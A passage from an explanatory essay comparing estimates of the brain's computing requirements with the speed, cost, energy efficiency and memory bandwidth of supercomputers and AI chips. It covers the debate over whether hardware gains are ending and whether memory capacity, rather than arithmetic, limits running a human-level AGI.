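| Moravec, 1998 | 1e14 | Retina, scaled by volume | The same, and equal work per unit of volume |
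| Kurzweil | 1e16; upper bound 1e19 | Signals at synapses | 200 signals per second at each connection |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 1e13 to 1e17 | Signals at synapses and firing decisions | 0.1 to 1 spikes per second; idle synapses cost nothing |
| Carlsmith, overall | 1e15 probably enough; under 10% that more than 1e21 is required | Judgement across four methods | The right software exists |
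| Byrnes | 1e14 or less | Signals at synapses, with lower inputs | One FLOP per spike; software runs the brain's algorithms directly |
| AI Impacts | 1e16 to 3e17 | Communication rate | The brain balances communication and arithmetic as computers do |
| Metaculus, January 2023 | 3e17 | Median of 108 forecasts | Measured five years after the first AGI |
| Sandberg, 2016 | At most about 1e22 | Energy supply and Landauer's principle | One FLOP can replace each irreversible operation |
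| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2e21 | A seven-layer network for each neuron | No smaller network would do |
| Dettmers | 1e21 | Neurons as convolutional networks | The cerebellum's work is necessary |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 1e20 to 1e21 for the brain; 1e16 to 1e25 for AGI | The brain as an anchor for AGI | 80% probability of being within four orders of magnitude |
| Brain emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom; Markram) | 1e15 to 4e29 | Simulation at a chosen level of detail | Which biological details matter |

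## How far computing speed has grown, and when it passed the brain estimates

When Moravec first estimated the brain's speed in the early 1970s, the computers in AI laboratories did about 1e6 instructions a second (1 MIPS) and cost about $1 million each. Moravec recalls that AI researchers had already been using computers of that speed for 20 years and continued to for roughly another 15. By the mid-1980s, a workstation costing tens of thousands of dollars was as fast as the old million-dollar machine. An H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, does a billion times as many operations a second as either.

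The largest computers of the 1970s were much faster than any that AI researchers had. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 had a peak speed of 1.6e8 FLOP/s and cost around $8 million. In the November 2026 edition of TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, the fastest machine was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.2e18 FLOP/s. That is about 14 billion times the Cray-1's peak, or a doubling every 18 months for fifty years.

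Carlsmith's two reference machines from 2020 fall between these extremes. Nvidia's V100 chip ran at about 1e14 FLOP/s and cost $10,000. Fugaku, then the fastest supercomputer, ran at about 4e17 FLOP/s and cost $1 billion. Fugaku was 4,000 times as fast but cost 100,000 times as much, partly because its price included its development and the network joining its processors. The two speeds are also for different kinds of arithmetic, 16-bit for the V100 and 64-bit for Fugaku.

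### The newest chips

Nvidia's newest AI chip is Rubin, which the company sells in racks of 72. The table compares Rubin's speeds, taken from Nvidia's specifications, with those of the H100 from 2022.

| Precision | H100 (FLOP/s) | Rubin (FLOP/s) | Rubin ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 6.7e13 | 3.3e13 | 0.5 |
| 16-bit | 9.9e14 | 4.0e15 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 2.0e15 | 1.75e16 | 9 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 3.5e16 | – |

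Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin is even higher, at 5e16, but it is for 4-bit numbers and counts operations on zeros, which the chip skips. In the four years between the H100 and Rubin, chips became four times faster at 16 bits, while the speed Nvidia lists at 64 bits fell. Comparing Rubin's headline figure with the H100's usual figure of 1e15 would overstate the growth as fiftyfold.

Comparisons with Blackwell, the previous generation, have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin is 5 times as fast as Blackwell for inference and 3.5 times as fast for training, both at 4 bits. Both ratios imply a Blackwell speed of 1e16 operations per second, but only Rubin's inference figure counts skipped zeros, so one of the comparisons must mix the two ways of counting.

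Google's newest chips are its eighth generation of Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the TPU 8t reaches 1.26e16 FLOP/s at 4 bits and is about 25% faster than the TPU 8i. The 8t has a little over a third of Rubin's speed at the same precision. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists both chips as "coming soon", along with an 8i Max with twice the 8i's computing power.

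Which of two machines is faster can depend on the precision used. NVIDIA publishes a specification for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, which would have a peak of 1.4e21 FLOP/s at 4 bits. That is about 500 times LineShine's theoretical peak at 64 bits, which is 2.7e18 FLOP/s according to Jon Peddie Research (2026). But at 64 bits, the 40,000 Rubin chips would reach only 1.3e18 FLOP/s, about half of LineShine's peak.

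LineShine gains much less from lower precision because it has no special circuits for it. TOP500 lists it at 7.9e18 FLOP/s on a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, 3.6 times its 64-bit score.

If Carlsmith's guess of 8 bits is right, speeds at the lower precisions are probably the ones to compare with the brain. But nobody has shown that the brain's work can be done entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, so it is safer to treat the 4-bit speeds as optimistic.

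### When machines passed each estimate

The supercomputer dates below are based on speed measured at 64-bit precision on the equation-solving test used to rank them. The chip dates are based on peak speed at the precision shown.

| FLOP/s | Brain estimate at that level | First top supercomputer | First chip under about $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 2002, Earth Simulator | 2016, Nvidia P100 (16-bit) |
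| 1e14 | Moravec; Byrnes's upper bound | 2005, BlueGene/L | 2017, Nvidia V100 (16-bit) |
| 1e15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough | 2008, Roadrunner | 2022, Nvidia H100 (8-bit) |
| 1e17 | Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 2018, Summit | Not passed |
| 1e21 | Carlsmith: under 10% that more is required | Not passed | Not passed |

The H100 falls 1% short of 1e15 at 16 bits, which is close enough to ignore here. In the first three rows, an affordable chip reached each level 12 to 14 years after the best supercomputer did, even though the chip speeds are for 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is easier than the arithmetic used to measure the supercomputers.

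Clusters of ordinary computers narrowed the gap. Moravec writes that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers and passed 1e13 operations per second for about $6 million, a record low price at the time.

Moravec's own forecasts were slightly cautious. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 1e13 operations per second by 2020 or 2030. By 2004 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 1e14 by about 2030. The RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming graphics card released in 2022, does 8.3e13, according to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*.

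No single chip at any price has reached 1e17. Rubin reaches about a third of that at 4 bits. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives a 4-bit speed of around 1e17 for its successor, Rubin Ultra, which is due in 2027. Rubin Ultra will probably cost at least $30,000, since sales figures from the research organisation Epoch AI imply that a Blackwell chip cost nearer $40,000 in 2025. A rack of 72 Rubin chips reaches 2.9e17 at 16 bits.

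The 1e21 row depends on what counts as one machine. The fastest supercomputer in the ranking is about 450 times too slow at 64 bits, but the largest AI data centres don't take part. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 opened in Memphis with about 100,000 H100s, or 1e20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Extrapolating that trend puts the record at 1e21 around July 2026, though a site that size normally divides its chips among many jobs.

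### Where the growth came from

For the first few decades, most of the improvement came from smaller and cheaper transistors. A 1974 chart by Moravec shows the price of one transistor falling a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. Moore's law, named after Intel's Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors at a given price doubles about every two years. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* says this trend has already stalled by some measures. Slides for a January 2026 talk by the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, also show the time between generations of manufacturing technology getting longer.

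Since the early 2000s, designers of graphics chips have used extra transistors almost entirely for parallelism, which means doing more operations at once rather than doing each one faster. LineShine has nearly 14 million processor cores. Parallelism helps only if a job divides into parts that can run at the same time. A neural network's computation divides very well, and so does the brain's, since billions of slow neurons work simultaneously.

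The next gain came from matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy to fetch each instruction and its numbers, and comparatively little to multiply them. A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers in one instruction, which spreads that overhead over many multiplications. The V100 was Nvidia's first chip with matrix units, and they roughly quadrupled its 16-bit speed. Matrix units only help with matrix multiplication, but that makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

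Lower precision also increases speed. The circuit for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits can more than double the speed. Rubin is over four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

Epoch AI's growth rates separate some of these effects:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per chip, at 16 bits | 36% | 2.3 years |
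| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| FLOP/s per watt, leading chips | 40% | 2 years |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI site | about 230% | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI site | about 130% | 10 months |

The first rate comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. It holds precision fixed and excludes the additional gains from new number formats and matrix units. Rubin fits the trend, with four times the H100's 16-bit speed after four years, or about 41% growth a year. Epoch AI's introduction to its database of chips gives a lower underlying growth rate of around 20% a year. By either estimate, a large part of the growth in headline speeds came from changes in the kind of arithmetic.

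The figure for performance per dollar is adjusted for inflation and for precision. The precision adjustment multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 36% to 66% growth a year. Performance per dollar barely moved from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. For energy efficiency, Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* puts the H100 at up to 1.4e12 FLOP/s per watt. An older Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found slower growth, with performance doubling every 2.1 years per dollar and every 3 years per watt.

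The last two rows of the table show how much growth came from building larger sites. The largest site's computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year, and its electrical power grew about 2.3-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a 1.4-fold yearly gain from better chips, which agrees with the 40% for energy efficiency. The rest of the growth came from higher spending. By March 2025 the hardware in Colossus had cost an estimated $7 billion, seven times as much as Fugaku.

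Spending is the source of growth that matters least for running one copy. A company that buys ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies, but each copy costs the same as before.

### What 1e15 FLOP/s costs

Rental prices for chips change from month to month, but the cost of owning one gives a reasonable idea of the rent. An H100 bought for $26,000 and run constantly for four years, or about 35,000 hours, costs 74 cents an hour. It draws about 700 watts, so electricity adds 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

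Epoch AI's price covers only the chip mounted on its card. If the server, network and building cost as much again, the total is about $1.55 an hour. An owner who rents it out also has to make a profit and allow for idle time, so a fair rent for 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits is around $2 an hour. Newer chips should be cheaper for the same work, since Epoch AI rates the best Blackwell chip at 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

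An earlier rental price is consistent with this. Byrnes noted in January 2023 that anyone could rent eight linked A100s, the generation before the H100, for less than $10 an hour. Together they perform about 2.5e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so 1e15 FLOP/s cost less than $4 an hour.

Electricity is a small part of these sums, and Byrnes calculates that an AGI could use 1,000 times as much power as the brain without being too expensive to run. The brain uses about 20 watts, so the machine would use 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, compared with his local minimum wage of $14.25. He originally allowed for a factor of 10,000, which would cost $20 an hour, but reduced it after a reader objected.

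NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site makes it possible to do the same sum for the brain estimates. It allows 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin chip, including a share of everything else on the site. At peak speed and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

- 1e15 FLOP/s takes a quarter of a chip at 16 bits and costs about 6 cents an hour.
- 1e17 takes 25 chips at 16 bits and costs about $6 an hour, or three chips and about 75 cents at 4 bits.
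- 1e21 takes 250,000 chips at 16 bits and costs about $62,000 an hour, or 29,000 chips and about $7,000 at 4 bits.

The cost of electricity is not an obstacle anywhere in the range of Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates, but at 1e21 FLOP/s, electricity alone would make a digital worker far more expensive than a human one.

### Whether the gains are nearly over

Tim Dettmers, whose estimate of 1e21 for the brain is among the highest, also doubts that chips will get much better. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the fact that a processor has to move data to where it calculates. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient, but they help much less with moving data, because the resources that takes depend on distance. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. He thinks a manufacturer could easily put 1e19 FLOP/s on one chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast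 enough to keep up.

Dettmers thinks the performance that a dollar buys peaked around 2018. He attributes all the gains since then to improvements that can each be made only once: 16-bit arithmetic, matrix units, faster memory, hardware for moving data in bulk, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers is known for his research on low-precision arithmetic, and he believes 4 bits is about the lowest useful precision. Going lower would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He expects some further gains from better-designed racks and data centres, but thinks these may run out in 2026 or 2027.

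The date of 2018 is hard to accept if it refers to how much computing a dollar buys. Carlsmith's price for the V100 and Epoch AI's figures for the best Blackwell chip imply that a dollar bought about nine times as much in 2025, even after correcting for precision. Dettmers could reply that matrix units and larger chips account for much of that, and Nvidia's recent chips partly support him. A Rubin chip is two pieces of silicon in one package, so its fourfold gain over the H100 at 16 bits is only twofold for each piece. It also draws about 1.8 kilowatts, according to 3DTested, which makes its 16-bit arithmetic only about 1.6 times as energy-efficient as the H100's, an improvement of 12% a year. At 8 bits the improvement is about 36% a year. Most of the recent gain in efficiency therefore came from hardware for low precision, which Dettmers says can't keep providing such gains. Rubin Ultra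 will double the speed again, but by using four pieces of silicon per package instead of two.

A week after Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu published a reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is a researcher at UC San Diego and a vice-president of Together AI, which rents out computing power and so has a commercial interest in the question. His main point, as summarized in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), is that software leaves most of the capacity of present chips unused. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of peak FLOP/s, and inference often achieves less than 10%. Fu thinks better software, designed together with the hardware, could yield another tenfold gain. He also points out that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show the effects of the newest and largest clusters.

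If Fu's figures are typical, useful arithmetic costs more today than it would at peak speed. Someone who needs 1e15 FLOP/s of actual work and achieves 20% of peak must rent five H100s, for about $10 an hour instead of $2. At 5% of peak, they would need twenty H100s, for about $40 an hour.

But better utilisation is also a one-time gain, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Going from 20% to 80% would give a factor of four, with little left to gain after that. The very low figures for inference may also be hard to improve, as Dettmers would expect, since a chip that is waiting for data can't calculate faster however good the software is. When the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data and Fu the unused performance. Both can be right about present chips, and they disagree mainly about how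 much of the waste is avoidable.

How much the dispute matters depends on the brain estimate. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, affordable chips have supplied it since 2022, and no further improvement is needed. If an AGI needs 1e21 FLOP/s, chips must keep improving. Even with 4-bit arithmetic, energy efficiency would have to keep rising by 40% a year until about 2043 before the electricity to run one copy cost less than $25 an hour, which is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's limit for the total cost.

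## Whether memory, not arithmetic, is the limit

An H100 running a 10-billion-parameter language model for a single user spends less than 1% of its time calculating and the rest fetching parameters from memory. A program that needs only 1e15 FLOP/s, which affordable chips have supplied since 2022, could therefore still run too slowly, or need many more chips than its arithmetic alone would require, if it has to store and move a lot of data.

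### Why processors wait for data

Processors and main memory are separate chips because factories make them in different ways. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that specialised memory chips store bytes cheaply, but logic circuits made by the same process are slower and use more power. So most of the numbers a program uses have to travel from one chip to another, which takes time and energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. Those figures are for an older generation of chips. Ma and Patterson's numbers for the newest memory imply about 200 picojoules for the same fetch, still far more than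 the arithmetic takes.

The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the "memory wall" in 1995. Suppose a processor has 80% of the data it needs in a small store of its own and fetches the other 20% from main memory, which means one fetch for every five operations. If a fetch takes longer than five operations, memory limits the overall speed, and a faster processor would just spend more of its time waiting for data.

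*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years over a 20-year period, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of the links between chips grew 1.4-fold every two years. Over the full 20 years, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

Part of the 60,000-fold gain probably comes from lower precision, since Gholami and colleagues attribute a more than tenfold gain to 16-bit arithmetic. Ma and Patterson's comparison, which holds precision fixed at 64 bits, still shows a gap between arithmetic and memory, though a smaller one. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold.

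### What the newest memory can do

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack memory chips and put the stack right next to the processor, with a thousand or more connections between the two. A stack supplied 128 GB a second in 2013 and about 2,000 GB a second in 2026. The H100 has five stacks and Rubin has eight. The table uses Patel and Singh's figures for the older chips and NVIDIA's for Rubin. The last column is the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

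| Chip | 16-bit FLOP/s | Bandwidth (bytes/s) | Capacity | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.1e14 | 2.0e12 | 80 GB | 156 |
| H100 | 9.9e14 | 3.35e12 | 80 GB | 296 |
| H200 | 9.9e14 | 4.8e12 | 141 GB | 206 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25e15 | 8.0e12 | 192 GB | 281 |
| Rubin | 4.0e15 | 1.92e13 | 288 GB | 208 |

At Rubin's launch, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave a higher bandwidth of 2.2e13 bytes per second. Even at the lower figure, bandwidth has grown 5.7-fold since the H100, while 16-bit arithmetic has grown fourfold. Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth to keep widening, but at 16 bits it has narrowed since 2022. It has widened only for programs that use the new low-precision formats. At 8 bits, Rubin can do about 910 operations per byte fetched, up from about 590 on the H100.

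According to Ma and Patterson, HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make, while the price of ordinary server memory fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. The capacity of a single memory chip is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold gain, counting from 2014, will take more than ten.

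### How many users can share one fetch

A program also has a ratio of FLOP to bytes, and if that ratio is lower than the chip's, memory bandwidth limits the program's speed. A language model writing text for one user at 16-bit precision does two operations for every two bytes it fetches, or 1 FLOP per byte. The chip could do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch each byte.

Gholami and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two small language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, which have nearly the same design and need about the same amount of arithmetic. BERT processes a whole passage at once, so each time it fetches a parameter, it uses it for many words. GPT-2 writes one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters again for each one. On the same Intel processor, GPT-2 took much longer at every text length they tested.

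The remedy is to use each fetched parameter for many users at once. An H100 needs about 300 simultaneous users to stay fully busy. Reading a prompt is similarly efficient because the model can process all its tokens in one pass. Speculative decoding gives even a single user some of this benefit. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once.

Sharing has limits, though, because each conversation needs its own key-value cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The chip has to read this cache again for every new token. For a model with GPT-3's design, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens would fill 618 GB, more than the 350 GB of the model itself. Newer designs need much less. Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, takes up 140 GB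 and needs 43 GB for a conversation of that length. But the caches for four such conversations still take up more memory than the model, and adding more users doesn't make reading them any more efficient.

Users can also share a fetch only if they use the same parameters. A system that learned on the job by changing its parameters would gradually become a different version for each user, and each version would need its own fetches.

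Ma and Patterson find that nearly all the recent developments in language models they review increase the demand for memory. Models that reason at length before answering produce more tokens and larger caches, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time have more parameters in total to store. The one exception on their list is diffusion models, which generate a whole answer at once and then refine it, so they need more arithmetic instead.

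### The case for a gaming computer

All this concerns language models. A future AGI might work differently, and the brain is the usual guide to what it would need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain's stored knowledge is surprisingly small:

1. At least 10% of the cortex mainly stores things a language model also knows, such as vocabulary, grammar and celebrity gossip.
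2. GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB, and Byrnes guesses that it knows 100 times as much about such things as any person. So that tenth of the cortex holds about 1 GB.
3. The whole cortex therefore holds about 10 GB.
4. An RTX 4090 gaming card fetches 1e12 bytes a second, so it could read all of that 100 times a second.

As a check, he notes that a person would accumulate 10 GB by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems to him rather a lot. He has no rigorous argument that 100 readings a second is enough for thinking at human speed, but he considers it very likely.

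Byrnes combined this with his estimate that 1e14 FLOP/s is more than enough arithmetic, and gave a 75% probability that a single gaming computer from January 2023 with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming computer from 2033 could run one at no less than a fifth of human speed. Both forecasts assume that researchers have had about three years to refine the software after learning how to make it.

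Byrnes's argument depends mostly on the guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person, and he says he is open to arguments that this is far off. One reader objected that the guess assumes the conclusion, because nobody knows whether a language model of 2022 stored enough for human-level use of language. Byrnes's answer for the rest of the cortex is stronger. Programs already recognise speech, label images and control robots at least decently, and he believes all of them would compress to under a gigabyte. He asks what all the information in the brain would be about if it held hundreds or thousands of gigabytes.

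### What 100 GB does to the claim

Byrnes revised the figure in June 2024, after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek, for example, had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates the text alone would compress to about 3 GB. But Peek also memorised telephone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows how much visual detail he kept. Byrnes now prefers to say that a brain stores at most about 100 GB.

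He left both probabilities unchanged. He explains in a footnote to the update that the difference between 10 and 100 GB has no strong consequences, because his argument already had a wide margin.

An RTX 4090 has enough bandwidth for 100 GB, since it could read all of it ten times a second and the average synapse passes on a spike at most about once a second. Byrnes doesn't discuss capacity in the footnote, but the card has only 24 GB of memory. The original 10 GB fits easily, while 100 GB would need five cards, which cost about $8,000 in total.

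The owner could put the overflow in the computer's main memory, but that is much slower than the card's. Two 64 GB modules of current server memory together supply about 100 GB a second, so reading the 76 GB that didn't fit on the card would take about three-quarters of a second. An AGI that needed all its knowledge for every thought would be far too slow on such a machine.

Byrnes gives a reason to think an AGI program wouldn't need all its knowledge on the card at once. If you show someone a painting and ask what it reminds them of, they may draw a blank until you mention a drawing they saw you make in eighth grade. Apparently the brain doesn't search everything it knows several times a second, and most memories stay inactive until another thought leads to them. A program could likewise keep its active memories on the card and fetch the others when needed. Language models that use only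 a fraction of their parameters for each token already combine a large store with a small active part.

So the claim about a single gaming computer holds if the true memory requirement is under about 20 GB, or if most of the knowledge can be kept in slower memory. Either is possible, since 100 GB is Byrnes's upper limit, not his best guess. But he should probably have lowered the 75% a little. The forecast for 2033 has more margin for error, because a card would need only about four times the memory of an RTX 4090, and memory chips should improve by roughly that much even at the recent slow pace.

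### Counting synapses instead

Jacob Cannell, who has written about brain-like hardware, points out in a post that Byrnes quotes that a 2022 graphics chip could do up to 1e15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 1e12 bytes from memory. That is a ratio of 1,000 to 1. In the brain the ratio is close to 1 to 1, because a synapse both stores its strength and applies it.

Cannell also read a draft of Byrnes's post. As Byrnes understood him, Cannell objected that memory and arithmetic trade off against each other, so squeezing the brain's memory into 10 GB would greatly increase the arithmetic needed. He also objected that a language model can't hold 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, because people are more capable. Byrnes rejected both objections but lowered his probabilities slightly. He also lists the possibility that AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes of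 memory among the most likely ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

A commenter on the post quantifies the first objection. The brain has about 1e14 synapses. If each takes one byte to store and passes on about one spike a second, a computer has to fetch 1e14 bytes a second, which takes the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. The commenter adds that the amount of compressed information the brain stores is irrelevant, because efficient circuits are never compact.

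Memory capacity is a much bigger problem than bandwidth here. Holding 1e14 bytes takes about 4,200 cards with 24 GB each, or about 350 Rubin chips, which fill five racks. Five Rubin chips would provide enough bandwidth. An engineer who works on AI chips assumed 6.8e13 synapses at one byte each and estimated that 960 data-centre chips would be needed, costing $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with the surrounding infrastructure. He considered that a small expense for an AI company, but it would be an absurd price for the equivalent of one worker.

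Fast memory is the wrong kind for this job because most of its speed would go unused. A full Rubin chip can read its entire memory in 15 milliseconds, but a brain-like program that fetches a synapse only when a spike arrives needs each byte once every one to ten seconds. The next table applies Ma and Patterson's rough figures for different kinds of memory to a store of 1e14 bytes. High-bandwidth flash is a proposed technology that would stack flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM.

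| Memory | Time to read all of it | Units needed for 1e14 bytes | Their combined power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack, 48 GB | 0.03 seconds | 2,100 | 83 kW |
| DDR5 server module, 64 GB | 1.3 seconds | 1,600 | 19 kW |
| High-bandwidth flash stack, 512 GB | 0.3 seconds | 200 | under 16 kW |
| Flash card, 4,096 GB | 17 minutes | 25 | 1.2 kW |

Enough ordinary server memory to hold 1e14 bytes would also supply 8e13 bytes a second, nearly as much as the commenter requires. Powering the memory would cost about $2 an hour. It would fill many servers, each needing a processor, but these are all standard parts. So even if Cannell's side is right, the hardware to run one copy exists, though a gaming computer would not be enough.

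### Sparse connections and the links between chips

Those calculations assume that the program accesses only the synapses that receive a spike, an approach that doesn't suit the matrix units in current AI chips. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a matrix of the connections in a patch of brain is mostly zeros.

The commenter estimates that even in the densest local patches of cortex, nine-tenths of the possible connections are missing. Including these zeros in the multiplication, 100 times a second, would take 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e14. Fetching them from memory at a byte each would take 1e17 bytes a second, the bandwidth of about 5,000 Rubin chips, so nobody would run a single copy that way.

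Nvidia's chips can skip zeros only if the zeros follow a regular pattern, two in every group of four values. Gholami and colleagues report that researchers can remove up to 80% of a neural network's connections with little loss of accuracy if they can choose any connections, but only about 30% of its neurons if the cuts must follow a regular structure. Irregular cuts save more in theory, but most of that saving is lost on real hardware.

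A program can store only the connections that exist, but then it also has to record where each one leads. Identifying one of 1e11 neurons takes 37 bits, or about five bytes, so the one-byte synapse could grow to six. Most connections are local and could use shorter addresses. The order of the list also matters, because HBM delivers at least 32 bytes at a time and flash about 4,000, so fetching scattered single bytes would waste nearly all the bandwidth. Storing all of a neuron's outgoing connections together avoids most of that waste, because each spike then needs only one continuous read.

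Any system spread over hundreds of chips also depends on the links between them. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a study of how AI and its hardware may develop over the next decade, predicts that delays and limited bandwidth in these links will become the main limits as models spread over more chips. For language models, Ma and Patterson think delay matters more than bandwidth, because the chips often exchange small messages and each token can't be produced until those messages arrive.

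A brain-like program should have less trouble with communication between chips, because the synapses stay in each chip's memory and only the spikes have to travel. If each of 1e11 neurons fires up to once a second, and identifying the neuron takes five bytes, the whole brain produces at most 5e11 bytes a second. A Rubin chip's links to the rest of its rack carry 3e12 bytes a second, so every chip could receive every spike. Delays are also less of a worry, since messages in a data centre take microseconds and neurons work in milliseconds.

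### Whether compression costs arithmetic

Byrnes's and Cannell's estimates of how much data an AGI has to hold differ by a factor of 10,000, or 1,000 after the revision. The disagreement depends on whether a program can store what the brain knows in much less space without doing much more arithmetic each time it uses that knowledge.

To do 1e14 operations a second while fetching 1e12 bytes a second from memory, a program has to use each byte about 100 times. A model that simulates the brain synapse by synapse uses each byte about once. Byrnes suggests how a program might reuse bytes more. If 1,000 different calculations use the same piece of knowledge, the brain needs 1,000 synapses for it, because a synapse's strength can't be used in a calculation elsewhere. A chip could store that knowledge as one number, fetch it once and use it 1,000 times, but only if the calculations happen close together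 in time. If they are spread over a minute, the chip probably has to fetch the number again for each one.

Byrnes's best example is vision. The part of the cortex that first processes images consists of hundreds of thousands of small columns, each handling a tiny patch of the visual field. As far as anyone knows, each column has to learn to detect edges separately. A convolutional network instead stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere, which saves an enormous amount of memory without adding any arithmetic. But all the visual areas together make up only 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes admits he has no comparably neat argument for most of the rest.

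The commenter's counterexample, from computer graphics, is a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene compactly but has to be run in full to find the colour of a single point. A conventional data structure for the same scene takes up far more memory and returns the colour almost at once. Another reader brought up the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical method for working out what an infinitely large network would learn without storing the network. Its running time grows with the square of the number of training examples, so it is useless for large datasets.

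Both kinds of case exist, so the commenter goes too far in calling the trade-off unavoidable. It can also be very mild. Gholami and colleagues describe a technique for training networks that recalculates some results instead of storing them, which cuts memory use up to fivefold with only 20% more arithmetic. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need fourfold with little loss of accuracy. But these savings are far smaller than a factor of 10,000, and nobody has shown a saving of that size for the kinds of work the cortex does, apart from vision.

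Byrnes also argues that if the brain used its huge memory to save arithmetic, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact language model does. He estimates that the language areas of the brain do 3e12 FLOP during a thought lasting 0.3 seconds, while GPT-3 needs 3e11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it. By that measure GPT-3 is ten times as efficient. The GPT-3 figure looks too low, because 3e11 FLOP covers only processing the token, and learning from it roughly triples the work. That reduces GPT-3's advantage to about threefold. The comparison also treats one token as equal to one thought, so it supports little more than the conclusion that the brain isn't thousands of times more efficient.

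The commenter largely accepts that the arithmetic is about equal, but says the brain's extra memory lets it learn language from a hundredth to a thousandth as much text as GPT-3 needed. If so, the extra synapses are for learning, and an AGI that has to learn new kinds of work might need extra memory too.

This seems to be the strongest argument for a large memory, and Byrnes has moved towards it. In his 2024 update, he writes that he now understands why a learning system benefits from far more capacity than its final knowledge needs, because it keeps track of a great many unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. He also regards continuous learning as critical for real AGI. He explains in a footnote that he didn't change the probabilities because he guesses that this tracking matters for fewer than 1% of the spikes that arrive at synapses, and that the program can consult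 a much smaller, compressed store for everything else.

The hypotheses still have to be stored. If they fill 1e14 bytes and the program uses them for 1% of spikes, it needs to read 1e11 to 1e12 bytes a second from storage. Twenty-five flash cards could hold the data and supply 1e11 bytes a second, but flash wears out when it is rewritten often, and learning requires rewriting. Byrnes expects that the same updates can somehow be made directly on a compressed version. Nobody has found a practical way to do this for a system like the brain, and until someone does, the memory requirement for an AGI that learns could be anywhere from 10 GB to 100 TB.

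### Putting memory next to logic

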